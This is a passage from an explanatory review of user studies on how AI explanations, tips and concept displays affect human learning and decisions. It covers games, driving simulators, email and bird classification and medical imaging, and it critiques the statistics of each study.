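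The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, but with only four puzzles per concept in each round, the later ones could easily have been less difficult. The grandmasters may also have learned, more generally, to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but consider it less likely because grandmasters search for unusual ideas all the time. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

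The researchers did run the missing comparison on their artificial student, which improved much less when trained on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games than on positions that shared a concept. To run the same check on people, they would have needed a second group of grandmasters to study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, although few players of that strength exist.

### Short tips for a virtual kitchen

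Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri tested a simpler kind of lesson in a much larger set of experiments. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they used an algorithm to find the single rule that would help people most in a kitchen game. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), gives detailed results.

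The player manages a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who have to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The chef is fast at cooking and slow at plating, and the server is the opposite. The hard part is deciding when to give workers a job they are bad at and when to leave them idle.

Each tip has the form "if this is true of the state, take this action". The algorithm chooses the tip ρ that maximises

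(1/k) Σᵢ Σₜ Q*(sᵢₜ, (aᵢₜ ⊕ ρ)(sᵢₜ))

The sums run over every step t of k games that earlier players played without tips. The player was in state sᵢₜ and chose action aᵢₜ. The symbol ⊕ means the tip's action replaces the player's wherever the tip applies. Q* is the value of an action if all later play is perfect.

As an invented example, suppose a tip would change two decisions in a recorded game. One change cuts the steps still needed from 30 to 26, and the other raises them from 12 to 13. The tip saves a net three steps in that game, and the algorithm compares this with what other tips would save. The calculation assumes that players who follow the tip will still face roughly the same situations as before, which Bastani and colleagues found to be a good approximation.

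The experiment compared four groups. One saw the algorithm's tip, and another saw no tip. A third saw the tip that earlier players had most often chosen, from a list of 13 or 14, as the most useful for newcomers. The fourth saw a tip from a naive algorithm, which looked for actions that are common in perfect play without accounting for how much each action matters.

In the normal version of the game, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. The algorithm's tip was "Chef should never plate". In the last round, the people who saw it needed 22.5 steps on average, while perfect play takes 20. Of this group, 35 per cent played perfectly, compared with 24 to 29 per cent in the other groups. The earlier players' tip, "Strategically leave some workers idle", was sound but too vague to use.

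The harder version had 1,011 participants. After two rounds the chef left, and they had to manage four more rounds with the other two workers. These were the tips for the understaffed kitchen:

| How the tip was chosen | Tip | Perfect play in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | "Server should cook twice" | 19% |
| Earlier players | "Server should cook once" | Under 1% |
| The naive algorithm | "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Under 1% |
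| No tip | – | Under 1% |

People without a tip took four rounds to reach the level that people given the algorithm's tip reached in their first round. The naive tip made people do worse than no tip, even though it describes something a perfect player does. It concerns the end of the game, when little time can still be saved, and draws people's attention away from cooking, which causes most of the delay.

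Many players at first ignored the algorithm's tip because they had just learned that the server cooks slowly, so the advice looked wrong. More of them followed the earlier players' milder version. Over the four rounds, compliance with the algorithm's tip more than doubled. One player, who had found the tip counter-intuitive, wrote that they had trouble, "so I tried it and came out ahead".

Players with this tip also adopted other parts of the best strategy, such as having the server chop once, which no tip had mentioned. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that people combined the tip with their own experience. Some of these changes may follow from the tip itself, since a server who cooks twice leaves the sous-chef free to plate. The tips stayed on screen during play, so the experiments show that people learn faster with a tip in view, but not what they would retain without it.

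### What the learners may have learned

The gains in Connect 4 have at least three possible explanations. People may have learned from the sentences to play better, or only to make the moves that earn points. Or the sentences may have helped simply because they were good instructions, which people could write without an AI system.

One experiment could separate these accounts. All participants would watch the same expert games. One group would watch without help, one would first read a card that lists the five concepts, and one would read concept sentences beside the moves. Afterwards, a strong Connect 4 program would rate every move they made, in addition to the original score. The results to expect are as follows:

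| What the sentences teach | Original score | Program's rating | Sentences compared with the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better play, through examples in context | Rises | Rises | Sentences do better |
| Only the moves that earn points | Rises | Does not rise | Either could do better |
| What any good instructions would teach | Rises | Rises | No difference |

The kitchen and restaurant studies make it less likely that all such gains come from the scoring, because both measured time, which people can't improve by repeating the words of an explanation. But the restaurant study found a significant advantage in unaided play over only one group, and the kitchen study had no unaided test, so neither can make up for the measure missing from the Connect 4 study.

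Whether the lesson needs an AI system depends on where its content comes from. The Connect 4 concepts were already in print, so the agent contributed good examples rather than new knowledge. In the understaffed kitchen, people who had played the game had the best tip on their list but most often chose a worse one, so the algorithm found something they had missed. A human analyst who worked out the perfect schedule could have found it too. AlphaZero's concepts are the best candidate for a lesson that only an AI system could supply, but the evidence that people learned them is the weakest.

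The kitchen tips also worked without giving any reason. An explanation would most likely have helped in the early rounds, when players rejected good advice because it looked wrong. "Server should cook twice, because this frees the sous-chef to plate" might have persuaded more of them to try it sooner. Comparing this sentence with the bare tip, then removing both for another round, would show whether the reason helps people learn or only helps them comply.

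## Deciding how much to say and when

In Connect 4, each player makes at most 21 moves, so a beginner can read a sentence explaining every one. The Lunar Lander agent chooses an action many times a second, and its reasons hardly change from one action to the next. Das and colleagues labelled 323,507 of its actions, and all but 809 had the same three concepts (centre, speed and tilt). Many also had a fourth, saving fuel, but this follows from the action, since firing a side engine always saves main-engine fuel. The data contain about 400 actions for every landing, so a player who read every explanation would see nearly the same concepts hundreds of times.

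### Filtering and grouping

Das and colleagues added two ways to shorten these explanations. *Information filtering* drops concepts that do not matter when the agent acts. An expert watches the trained agent land several times to find the values at which it starts making corrections. The agent begins firing its left engine against sideways drift when its horizontal position passes 0.15 (the centre is 0), so the explanation mentions the centre only beyond that point. It mentions tilt only above 0.01 or below −0.05, where the agent starts switching rapidly between its side engines. Speed has no threshold because Das and colleagues link it directly to the main engine, which the agent fires to avoid crashing.

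Tilting one way is presumably no more dangerous than tilting the other, so the uneven limits for tilt probably reflect this agent's habits. A differently trained agent might need different limits. Das and colleagues also calculated how many concepts other thresholds would remove, and found that their own thresholds lie near the bend in the resulting curves. That makes their choice reasonable, but they acknowledge that only further user studies could show how it affects learners.

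*Temporal grouping* looks through a run of play for a repeating pattern of concepts and replaces the separate sentences with one instruction. Here are four invented steps in which the lander is slightly tilted but close to the centre:

| Step | Action | Position | Tilt | All concepts | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fire left engine | 0.09 | 0.06 | Centre, speed, tilt, main fuel | Tilt |
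| 2 | Fire right engine | 0.08 | 0.05 | Centre, speed, tilt, main fuel | Tilt |
| 3 | Fire left engine | 0.07 | 0.04 | Centre, speed, tilt, main fuel | Tilt |
| 4 | Fire right engine | 0.06 | 0.03 | Centre, speed, tilt, main fuel | Tilt |

The position stays below 0.15, so filtering removes the mention of the centre. The paper's examples of filtered sentences for side engines mention neither speed nor fuel, so the table drops those too. Without filtering, the player would read four sentences of 26 words each. Filtering cuts each to seven words, such as "Fire left engine because it decreases tilt". Grouping then combines the four into one instruction: "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt."

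Filtering can also interfere with grouping. If the lander drifted back and forth across 0.15, "centre" would appear in some steps but not others, which would break the pattern. Grouping also requires knowing the next four actions. A recording includes them, but a program helping in a live game would have to predict them.

### The Lunar Lander study

Das and colleagues tested both methods on 105 novices in seven groups of 15. The procedure was the same as in Connect 4, except that participants watched the expert play one game instead of three. The lander's starting position and initial push varied from game to game, in the same way for all participants. The table shows the average change in reward per action.

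| What participants read | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.051 | 0.191 |
| The action | −0.049 | 0.136 |
| The action and the values of all actions | −0.067 | 0.211 |
| The full list of concepts | −0.043 | 0.192 |
| Concepts with filtering | 0.034 | 0.190 |
| Concepts with grouping | 0.100 | 0.154 |
| Concepts with filtering and grouping | 0.156 | 0.182 |

The kind of explanation had a significant effect (F(6, 98) = 3.67, p < 0.01). Participants who read the filtered and grouped sentences improved significantly more than those who read nothing (t = 3.15), the action (t = 3.35), the values (t = 3.59) or the full list (t = 3.19). Filtering or grouping alone did not achieve this. The difference from the full list is borderline, because the published averages and standard deviations give a t of about 3.0, roughly the minimum for significance in Tukey's test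 with seven groups.

S2E made almost no retrieval errors in this game, so such errors cannot explain why the full list failed. An explanation can therefore be correct and still teach nothing, most likely because a learner cannot tell which part of it matters at that moment.

The four groups that read concepts cover every combination of grouping and filtering, which allows a more sensitive analysis than comparing pairs of groups. On average, grouping added 0.13 points per action (p ≈ 0.006) and filtering added 0.07 (p ≈ 0.16). Das and colleagues did not report this calculation, but it suggests that grouping accounted for most of the improvement.

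It is therefore unclear whether the concepts themselves helped. "Alternate firing left and right engine" describes a technique that a sentence about a single step can't convey, and it might help even without a reason attached. A group that read only the grouped actions would have settled this, but the study did not include one.

### Instructions at speed

Participants in the Lunar Lander study stepped through the expert's game one action at a time. A real vehicle does not wait for its driver to finish reading. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance*, studied 41 licensed drivers who were new to racing. In a moving simulator, they drove a track, watched an AI coach drive four laps, and drove again. Three of the four groups received explanations during two of the coach's laps, which it drove more slowly:

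| Explanation | Participants | Distance from the ideal line, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken directions ("Move the car to the left edge of the track") | 10 | About 0.3 metres more improvement (p < 0.05) |
| Spoken directions and spoken reasons | 11 | No significant difference |
| A line projected on the track, and spoken reasons | 10 | About 0.3 metres more improvement (p < 0.05) |

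The drivers who heard both directions and reasons complained of being overwhelmed, even though the messages never overlapped. Kaufman and colleagues think the directions contributed to this, because a driver has to translate "the left edge" into a particular spot on the track, while a projected line shows the spot. Drivers who heard only directions kept closer to the line. But they missed the reasons, which dealt partly with speed, and their top speed rose by 9 miles per hour less than that of drivers who had watched without explanations.

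The groups were small, and the reported tests compare each one only with the control group. The evidence for choosing a projected line over spoken directions therefore comes partly from the interviews, in which people who had not seen the line often asked for one.

### Building a house with an agent

The racing students did not have to drive while the coach talked. Paleja and colleagues ran two Minecraft experiments that show how much difference it makes when people have to do the task while taking in an explanation.

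In the first, 48 people watched about ten minutes of house-building for each kind of explanation. The researchers stopped them every two minutes to ask what was happening, how the agent made decisions and what it would do next. Participants saw no explanation, a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", or a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no questions that lead to the agent's next action). Both explanations helped people understand how the agent made decisions, and the tree helped more than the phrase. Only the tree made people better at predicting the agent's behaviour.

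In the second, 30 people built the house with the agent as quickly as they could. Each had first built it alone. Their solo times fell into two clusters, which Paleja and colleagues called novices (13 people) and experts (17). Even the novices had at least 20 hours of experience with Minecraft. Everyone then played three rounds in random order, one with no explanation, one with status phrases and one with decision trees. They believed they were working with three different agents, but the program was the same each time.

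Novices finished faster with status phrases than with the tree or no explanation (both p < 0.05). Observers had learned the most from the tree, but it gave novices no measurable benefit when they had to build a house. Experts took longer when they had explanations (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05). They were also slower when the display included the agent's guess about what the experts were doing than when it covered only the agent's own choices.

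Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already knew well enough what the agent would do, so reading about it hindered them more than it helped. This is plausible, but the researchers grouped participants after seeing how their solo times clustered, and the result for experts is only just significant. The finding needs to be replicated with groups defined beforehand.

Ratings were again a poor guide to performance. Participants felt closer to the agent with the tree and rated it as more intelligent than the agent without explanations, although the tree made nobody faster.

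If the harm comes from reading explanations during play, one remedy is to show them between rounds. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, with 50 people playing four rounds in each of two kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked-AI. One group studied the agent's decision tree after each round, and another played with the same agent without seeing the tree. Seeing the tree had no measurable benefit in either kitchen.

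A third group could edit the tree, for example by changing what the agent did when a pot was full. In the larger kitchen, where the two players could work separately or together, these participants outscored those who could only view it (p < 0.05), but editing did not significantly improve scores in the other kitchen. People who were familiar with decision trees improved more in the larger kitchen, so editing may suit engineers better than ordinary users.

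With ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from seeing the tree. Participants also had little to see, because the simplified trees had only two or three possible outcomes. An agent controlled by a neural network, which gave no explanations, scored higher than all the tree-based agents in one kitchen and all except the editable one in the other. It was a stronger player from the start, and seeing how a weaker teammate made decisions did not make up for the difference.

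### Announcements in a shared kitchen

Fernandes and Sardinha returned to explanations during play, with an agent that had learned its policy instead of following rules written by hand. It chooses among twelve subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and reconsiders its choice at every time step. In a pilot test with eight graduate students, Fernandes and Sardinha found that people could not follow a message at every step, let alone react to it. They therefore limited messages to four triggers:

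- *Blocking:* the person is standing in the agent's way. The message begins "Moving around you to", followed by the subtask.
- *Critical path:* the agent has chosen a subtask that is essential to the task.
- *Distance:* the agent has travelled a set distance since its last message.
- *Subtask change:* the agent has switched to something new.

A six-second cooldown followed each message, so an 80-second game could include at most 14 messages. One group read the messages, which stayed on screen for four seconds, and another heard the same words from a speech synthesiser. A control group received no messages. Fernandes and Sardinha excluded people who had failed checks on the instructions, leaving 38 participants who each played four games.

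| Group | Participants | Average improvement per game |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 14 | 5.39 points |
| Text | 14 | 8.00 points |
| Speech | 10 | 11.20 points |

Players without messages scored 125.0 on average and players with them scored 114.2, but the difference was not significant (t(36) = −1.53, p = 0.136). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of messages runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so messages are unlikely to have raised scores much but may have lowered them substantially. Text and speech led to similar scores (p = 0.745).

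The differences in improvement were not significant either (p = 0.236), though the speech group gained about 17 points more than the control group over four games. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster without raising their best performance. But if the groups finished at the same level, the ones that improved faster must have started lower, which could mean that the messages distracted people at first and they gradually learned to cope. Both interpretations fit the data, and they lead to opposite advice about whether to show messages to beginners.

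These participants rated their familiarity with games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, so their lower scores with explanations resemble the experts' slower building in Minecraft. The study had no comparable group of inexperienced players, so it could not test whether explanations would have helped them.

Several people in the text group said they had not noticed the messages until later games. Nobody in the speech group said this, but speech may have had a different drawback. The full version of the paper reports that speech significantly weakened the bond people felt with the agent, while the shorter published version reports no significant effect on any rating of the collaboration. Fernandes and Sardinha think a voice leads people to expect a partner who keeps to a plan. This agent has no plan, so it could announce that it was taking an onion to the pot and then switch to another action on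 the way.

### Practical choices

A designer has to decide how many concepts a message contains, what triggers it, whether it is written or spoken, and whether users have to ask for it.

A simple way to check the number of concepts is to hide the recommended action and ask people which action the explanation belongs to. If "closer to the centre, slower and less tilted" could describe any of them, the message needs fewer or more specific concepts. Complaints that the system's behaviour seems arbitrary suggest that people are getting too little explanation. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), an AI system helped people solve a problem by making some of the moves. Five participants said they wanted to know why it made its moves, and one suspected it of choosing wrong moves "on purpose".

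A trigger works well if the message arrives while the user can still act on it. "I'm getting an onion" helps someone who is about to fetch one, but not someone already carrying soup to the counter. The clearest sign of a bad trigger is an announcement that the agent then contradicts. Designers can use the game's logs to count how often the agent abandons a subtask it has just announced. They should also check whether a cooldown holds back urgent messages because a trivial one has just appeared.

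The choice between text and speech depends partly on the message's content. Kaufman and colleagues' results support showing a location and speaking the reason for it. Text has failed if users cannot recall seeing it, as happened in Overcooked. Speech may be causing problems if users ask for shorter messages or stop what they are doing to listen.

There is only weak evidence for letting users request explanations as a way to avoid interruptions. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this in a game in which a person walks to one of several work stations and an agent has to guess which one and bring the right tool. Some participants always saw which stations the agent still considered possible, some could press a button to see them, and some never saw them. Among 279 people, the three groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps (p = 0.965), the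 time taken (p = 0.928) or the reported workload (p = 0.235). Those who pressed the button more often did no better. The display may have added little because the agent's movements already revealed much of what it was guessing.

Help on request can also replace the effort through which people learn. In *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), 55 participants had 30 minutes to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Of these, 44 could ask a computer or a robot what it would do next and why, and the other 11 had no help. Those without help ended up knowing more about the task. That group was small, and the explanations may not have caused the difference, because the assistants also supplied the next action. Still, a learner who asks for the answer at every step is probably getting too much help.

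When explanations are available on request, it is a warning sign if users never request them or request them constantly. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) connects never requesting them with blind over-reliance, and constantly requesting them with fragmented attention. When explanations appear automatically, the warning sign is that people perform better with them switched off. Designers should test this separately for beginners and experienced users, and repeat the test as the beginners gain experience, because an explanation that helps in the first week may only slow people down by the tenth.

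## Showing concepts beside a recommendation

Someone judging an email or a photograph can usually read an explanation before deciding, so its timing matters less than it does for a driver or a cook. But the concepts still have to add something to the AI's answer. Bogani and colleagues used a concept bottleneck model to test this in two studies with 705 people in total.

### Emails and sparrows

In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Most people know this task from daily life, but the concepts are partly subjective. "Problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" indicate fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" indicate a legitimate message. The researchers removed the senders' addresses because a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts.

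In the other study, 342 people looked at photographs and decided whether each bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Few people know these species, so participants first saw three examples of each. A yellow or orange eyebrow, a chest of the same colour and plain sides suggest a Le Conte's sparrow, while a crest, a white throat and a striped chest suggest a Savannah sparrow. These concepts are easier to check than those for emails. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts separately, they agreed on 90 per cent of labels for the birds and 74 per cent for the emails.

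Each study had four groups:

- *No support:* people saw only the email or photograph.
- *Label only:* they also saw the AI's answer.
- *Fixed concepts:* they saw the answer and six boxes that showed which concepts the AI had detected.
- *Editable concepts:* they saw the same boxes and could click on any of them to switch a concept on or off, after which the AI recomputed its answer.

Everyone classified ten items, and the AI was right on eight of them. The table shows how often people were right.

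| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people did significantly better with either kind of concept display than with no support. The label alone helped significantly with emails (p = 0.043) but not with birds (p = 0.512). People who saw concepts did not do significantly better in either task than people who saw only the label.

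The concepts may still have helped. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4. With editable concepts, the odds of naming the right bird were about 1.4 times the odds with the label alone. The published standard error gives this ratio a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.1, before any correction for multiple tests. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight drop in accuracy to a rise from 79 to nearly 90 per cent.

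The groups with concepts also scored slightly higher than the AI's 80 per cent, although Bogani and colleagues did not report a test of this difference. They had chosen the items so that the AI was right on 80 per cent of them. On a full set of 1,000 test emails, the model was right 92.3 per cent of the time, which would leave users fewer mistakes to catch.

Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks. Of those who failed the checks, 130 were in the group without support and only 9 in the group with editable concepts. The researchers suspect that people without support overlooked the checks because they were not used to reading text on the screen. To even out the groups, they stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. The results were the same when they analysed only those 400. If the exclusions had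 any effect, they probably left unusually attentive people in the unsupported group, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it is.

### Where the gains came from

An overall score combines eight items with right advice and two with wrong advice. The table separates the two kinds for the bird items. Bogani and colleagues report the figures for right advice and the 60 per cent in the last row. The other figures for wrong advice are calculated from the overall scores and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

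| Support | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% | 73% |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% | 79% |
| Fixed concepts | 90% | about 50% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | 89% | 60% | 83% |

For editable concepts, the overall score is 0.8 × 89 + 0.2 × 60 = 83.2 per cent. Compared with no support, people gained 15 points on the photographs that the AI got right and lost about 9 on those it got wrong. Because right advice was four times as common, this comes to about 12 points gained and 2 lost. The benefit came from accepting good advice, and people with concepts were probably no better at catching mistakes than people who had never seen the AI's answer. (None of the differences on wrong advice was significant after correction.)

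On the emails, by contrast, fixed concepts seem to have helped people resist bad advice, as designers hope they will. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). When the AI was right, both groups were right about 87 per cent of the time, judging by the overall scores. But the AI was wrong on only two out of ten emails, so the 13-point gain adds less than three points to the overall score.

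There is also reason to doubt this result. People with editable concepts saw the same boxes, yet they did not do significantly better than the label-only group on emails that the AI got wrong. If seeing the boxes helps people notice the AI's mistakes, being able to click on them should not remove that benefit. The bird study did not replicate the finding either.

### How people used interventions

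Koh and colleagues had simulated interventions in which every correction was true. Real users are less thorough.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of interventions over ten items | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Participants who never intervened | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |
| Share of wrongly detected concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Share of correctly detected concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
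| Accuracy on items with an intervention | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without one | 83% | 79% |

People clicked mainly where the AI had made a mistake, so they understood what the boxes were for. But they left most mistakes uncorrected, partly because about a third of them never clicked. Among the rest, a typical person changed about half of the wrong concepts in the bird photographs and about a third of those in the emails.

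Interventions were associated with better answers for birds (p < 0.001) but not for emails (p = 0.248). Bogani and colleagues emphasise that the bird concepts are clearer. Their supplementary tables suggest another reason, which is that correcting concepts can improve the bird model much more than the email model. Giving the bird model the correct value of every concept raises its accuracy on the test photographs from 81.4 to 100 per cent, because the researchers chose six concepts whose labels differ between the two species. Doing the same for the email model raises its accuracy only from 92.3 to about 93 per cent.

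After excluding the 30 people who never clicked, Bogani and colleagues found that the rest of the editable group classified 86 per cent of the birds correctly, significantly more than the label-only group's 79 per cent (p = 0.049). This is their main evidence that interacting with concepts helps more than seeing a label. They attribute the improvement mainly to better resistance to the AI's errors, since accuracy on wrong advice rose from 60 to 65 per cent. Accuracy on right advice rose only from 89 to 91 per cent, but four times as many items had right advice, so this smaller rise probably contributed more to the total (1.6 points against 1.0). The people who clicked did significantly better than the label-only group only on right advice (p = 0.031).

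A more basic problem with the comparison is that people who choose to click may be more careful or more interested in birds, while the label-only group still includes its careless members. Judging from the scores, the 30 people who never clicked were right about 78 per cent of the time, almost the same as people who saw only the label. That result is consistent with unused boxes having no effect, but also with less motivated people skipping the boxes.

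Excluding the same kind of participant from both studies raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to no support, from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds. The gain for emails weakens Bogani and colleagues' argument that motivation cannot explain the whole result, which relies on the email study showing no comparable improvement. A better argument is that people who clicked did better on the photographs where they intervened than on the others. Differences between people cannot explain this, although people may have clicked where the features were easiest to see. Researchers could settle the question by requiring a random half of participants to check every box before answering.

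### Confidence, trust and wrong concepts

Concepts did not change people's confidence in their answers about emails. For birds, people with editable concepts were more confident than people without support (medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, p = 0.025), but not significantly more confident than the label-only group. The clearest difference was in the lowest rating, which people without support gave to about one photograph in ten and people with fixed concepts gave about a third as often.

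Bogani and colleagues measured trust with eight statements that participants rated from 1 to 7. The average rating did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI support in either study. When the researchers left out the people who never clicked, one statement in particular, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user," got lower ratings from people who had used the boxes than from people who had seen only labels. The medians were 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds.

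The researchers take this as a sign that interacting with the concepts may undermine trust. Another possible explanation is that sceptical people were more likely to click. Lower trust may also be warranted, because the AI was only slightly better than unsupported novices. It was right on 80 per cent of the items, and they were right on 73 to 76 per cent.

A wrong concept could do harm even when the final answer is right. The email model detected the request in only 7 per cent of the test emails labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment. If an email says "please open the attached invoice" but the attachment box beside it is grey, a user may reasonably wonder what else the AI has missed.

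Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect in the bird study, using only the photographs that the AI had classified correctly. With fixed concepts, each wrongly detected concept multiplied the odds that a person answered correctly by 0.72 (the *odds ratio*). A person who accepts the right answer 90 per cent of the time with no wrong concepts would accept it 87 per cent of the time with one and 82 per cent with two. With editable concepts, the paper's text gives an odds ratio of 1.12, but its table gives 1.21. The table is probably correct, because only its figure fits the other numbers in the analysis.

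The two odds ratios differ significantly from each other (p = 0.042), but neither differs significantly from 1 (no effect). The interval for fixed concepts runs from 0.32 to 1.59. Only 16 photographs were involved, none with more than two wrong concepts, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory and probably underpowered. It is a reason to test whether editing protects people from the effects of wrong concepts, but it does not establish that wrong concepts make people less likely to follow good advice.

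### Blackjack players and skin specialists

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) varied the AI's accuracy in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In their main study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack, a card game in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. After one game without help, they received a suggested move each time from a concept bottleneck model, whose concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. For half of the players, the model was right 98.9 per cent of the time on test data. The other half had a model that was right 81.3 per cent of the time, because the researchers had trained it on aces and sevens from a different deck.

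Some players saw only the suggested move, and others also saw the concepts. The rest saw both and could change each concept with a slider, and half of this group also had saliency maps. The table shows how often players chose the move that a strategy guide recommends.

| What players had | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
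| Concepts and sliders, sliders not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts, sliders and maps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Concepts, sliders and maps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Furby and colleagues state in their abstract that greater agreement with the model did not significantly increase accuracy, but they report in their results that players who saw concepts without sliders were significantly more accurate than players who saw only the move (p = 0.042). That test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.084. With 26 players in each group, the result is at best suggestive evidence that seeing concepts improved accuracy.

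The sliders did not produce a significant gain. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them, and the table suggests that they helped only with the less accurate model. This is plausibly because the more accurate model detected 99.8 per cent of concepts correctly, which left almost nothing to fix. When people changed its concepts, its suggestions became worse.

The paper's summary figures contain several errors. The results table gives an average of 83.3 per cent for players who intervened and 84.7 per cent for those who did not, but the text describes the opposite trend. The separate groups average about 84.5 and 83.0 per cent respectively, so the labels are probably swapped. The rows for all players with each model repeat the results of the players who saw no explanation. The text also gives 99.8 and 96.4 per cent as the models' accuracy at choosing moves, but these figures are for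 detecting concepts.

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often players agreed with the model. Players who saw concepts agreed more often than those who did not (one-tailed p = 0.036). Agreement was also higher on moves where players used the sliders, at 86.7 per cent compared with 77.1 per cent on other moves. But the 86.7 per cent includes agreement with any suggestion the model made before, during or after the player adjusted the sliders. Agreement with its original suggestion was 76.7 per cent. A player could adjust the sliders until the model recommended the move she already wanted, and this would be counted as trust.

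In a smaller study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each examined ten photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. All the doctors could see and change its concepts, and half also had saliency maps. The doctors were right 78.3 per cent of the time, and those who changed concepts did about as well as those who did not (78.6 and 78.0 per cent). No doctor worked without the model or saw only its answer, so the study cannot show whether the concepts helped.

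The doctors agreed with the model's first answer on 81.8 per cent of the photographs where they did not intervene and on 65.6 per cent of those where they did. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's real accuracy of 70 per cent. A simpler explanation is that doctors intervened because they already disagreed. An agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy also would not show that doctors trusted the right answers, since a doctor who agrees with the model on seven photographs out of ten may be agreeing on the three that it got wrong.

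Other evidence from doctors is also limited. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) covers six studies of concept-based explanations, the largest with 46 participants. In one, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concepts. Two studies in the same field, each with ten radiologists, found no such benefit from explanations resembling heat maps. The review concludes that the type of explanation matters, but acknowledges that the studies also differ in design.

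### Advice on a series of decisions

An adviser can also recommend one action after another, as the planning program did in the restaurant game. Subgoals helped players of that game spot some of the program's faulty suggestions. Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues built an adviser for a simulated taxi driver in a city of 400 squares (*ADESSE*, 2024). One part predicts how many passengers will want a taxi in each square, and another uses those predictions to recommend where to drive.

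The explanation has three parts. It lists the factors that most influenced a prediction, such as the weather or recent requests. Arrows show what the adviser would recommend from every square, with darker arrows where the choice matters more. The third part is the closest to a concept. It colours each square according to how well demand compares with supply, an idea that taxi companies already use:

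φ = 0.75 × (requests / taxis) + 0.25 × (requests / average requests per square)

A square with six expected requests and three available taxis, in a city that averages two requests per square, gets a value of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. The exception is a square with no taxis, which gets 0 however many people are waiting. The map would therefore colour it as one of the worst places for a driver to go, even though it could be the best.

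Each of 28 people drove for 12 steps with these explanations and 12 with saliency maps, in random order. They chose their actions about 27 per cent faster with the new explanations (p = 0.007) and rated them higher on all seven questions. Schleibaum and colleagues also state in their abstract that people earned a higher reward, but the difference (98.2 against 90.2 points) was not significant (p = 0.08). Each saliency-map explanation consisted of five separate maps, so people may have chosen faster with the new explanations only because they had less to look at. Because nobody drove with the advice alone, the study cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

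Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tried an approach that requires no explanation and does not ask people to judge the AI at all. In their game, a fire spreads through a forest of 100 tiles, and at each step the player chooses one burning tile to extinguish. An AI agent scores every burning tile, with 1 for the best choice and 0 for the worst. The player may choose only a tile a that satisfies

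q(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

where q(a) is the tile's score, W is a small random bonus and ε sets how much freedom the player has. Suppose four tiles have scores of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2. Leaving the bonus aside, an ε of 0.1 lets the player choose between the first two. An ε of 1 allows all four, and an ε of 0 leaves only the AI's favourite.

The researchers tested many values of ε with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 games. Players did best when ε was about 0.1, beating people who played without restrictions by about 30 per cent and the AI agent alone by 2.3 per cent (p = 0.01). The score depends on how many tiles catch fire, so these percentages roughly describe how much less forest burned.

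The advantage over the AI is small, though, and the researchers picked the best value of ε after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the advantage. They also acknowledge that they tested only one simple game. If the AI wrongly rules out the best action, the player cannot choose it, a drawback that is not visible in the average score. The player also isn't told why an action is missing. Showing concepts beside the remaining actions might help people choose between them, but Straitouri and colleagues did not test this.

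### When concepts are worth showing

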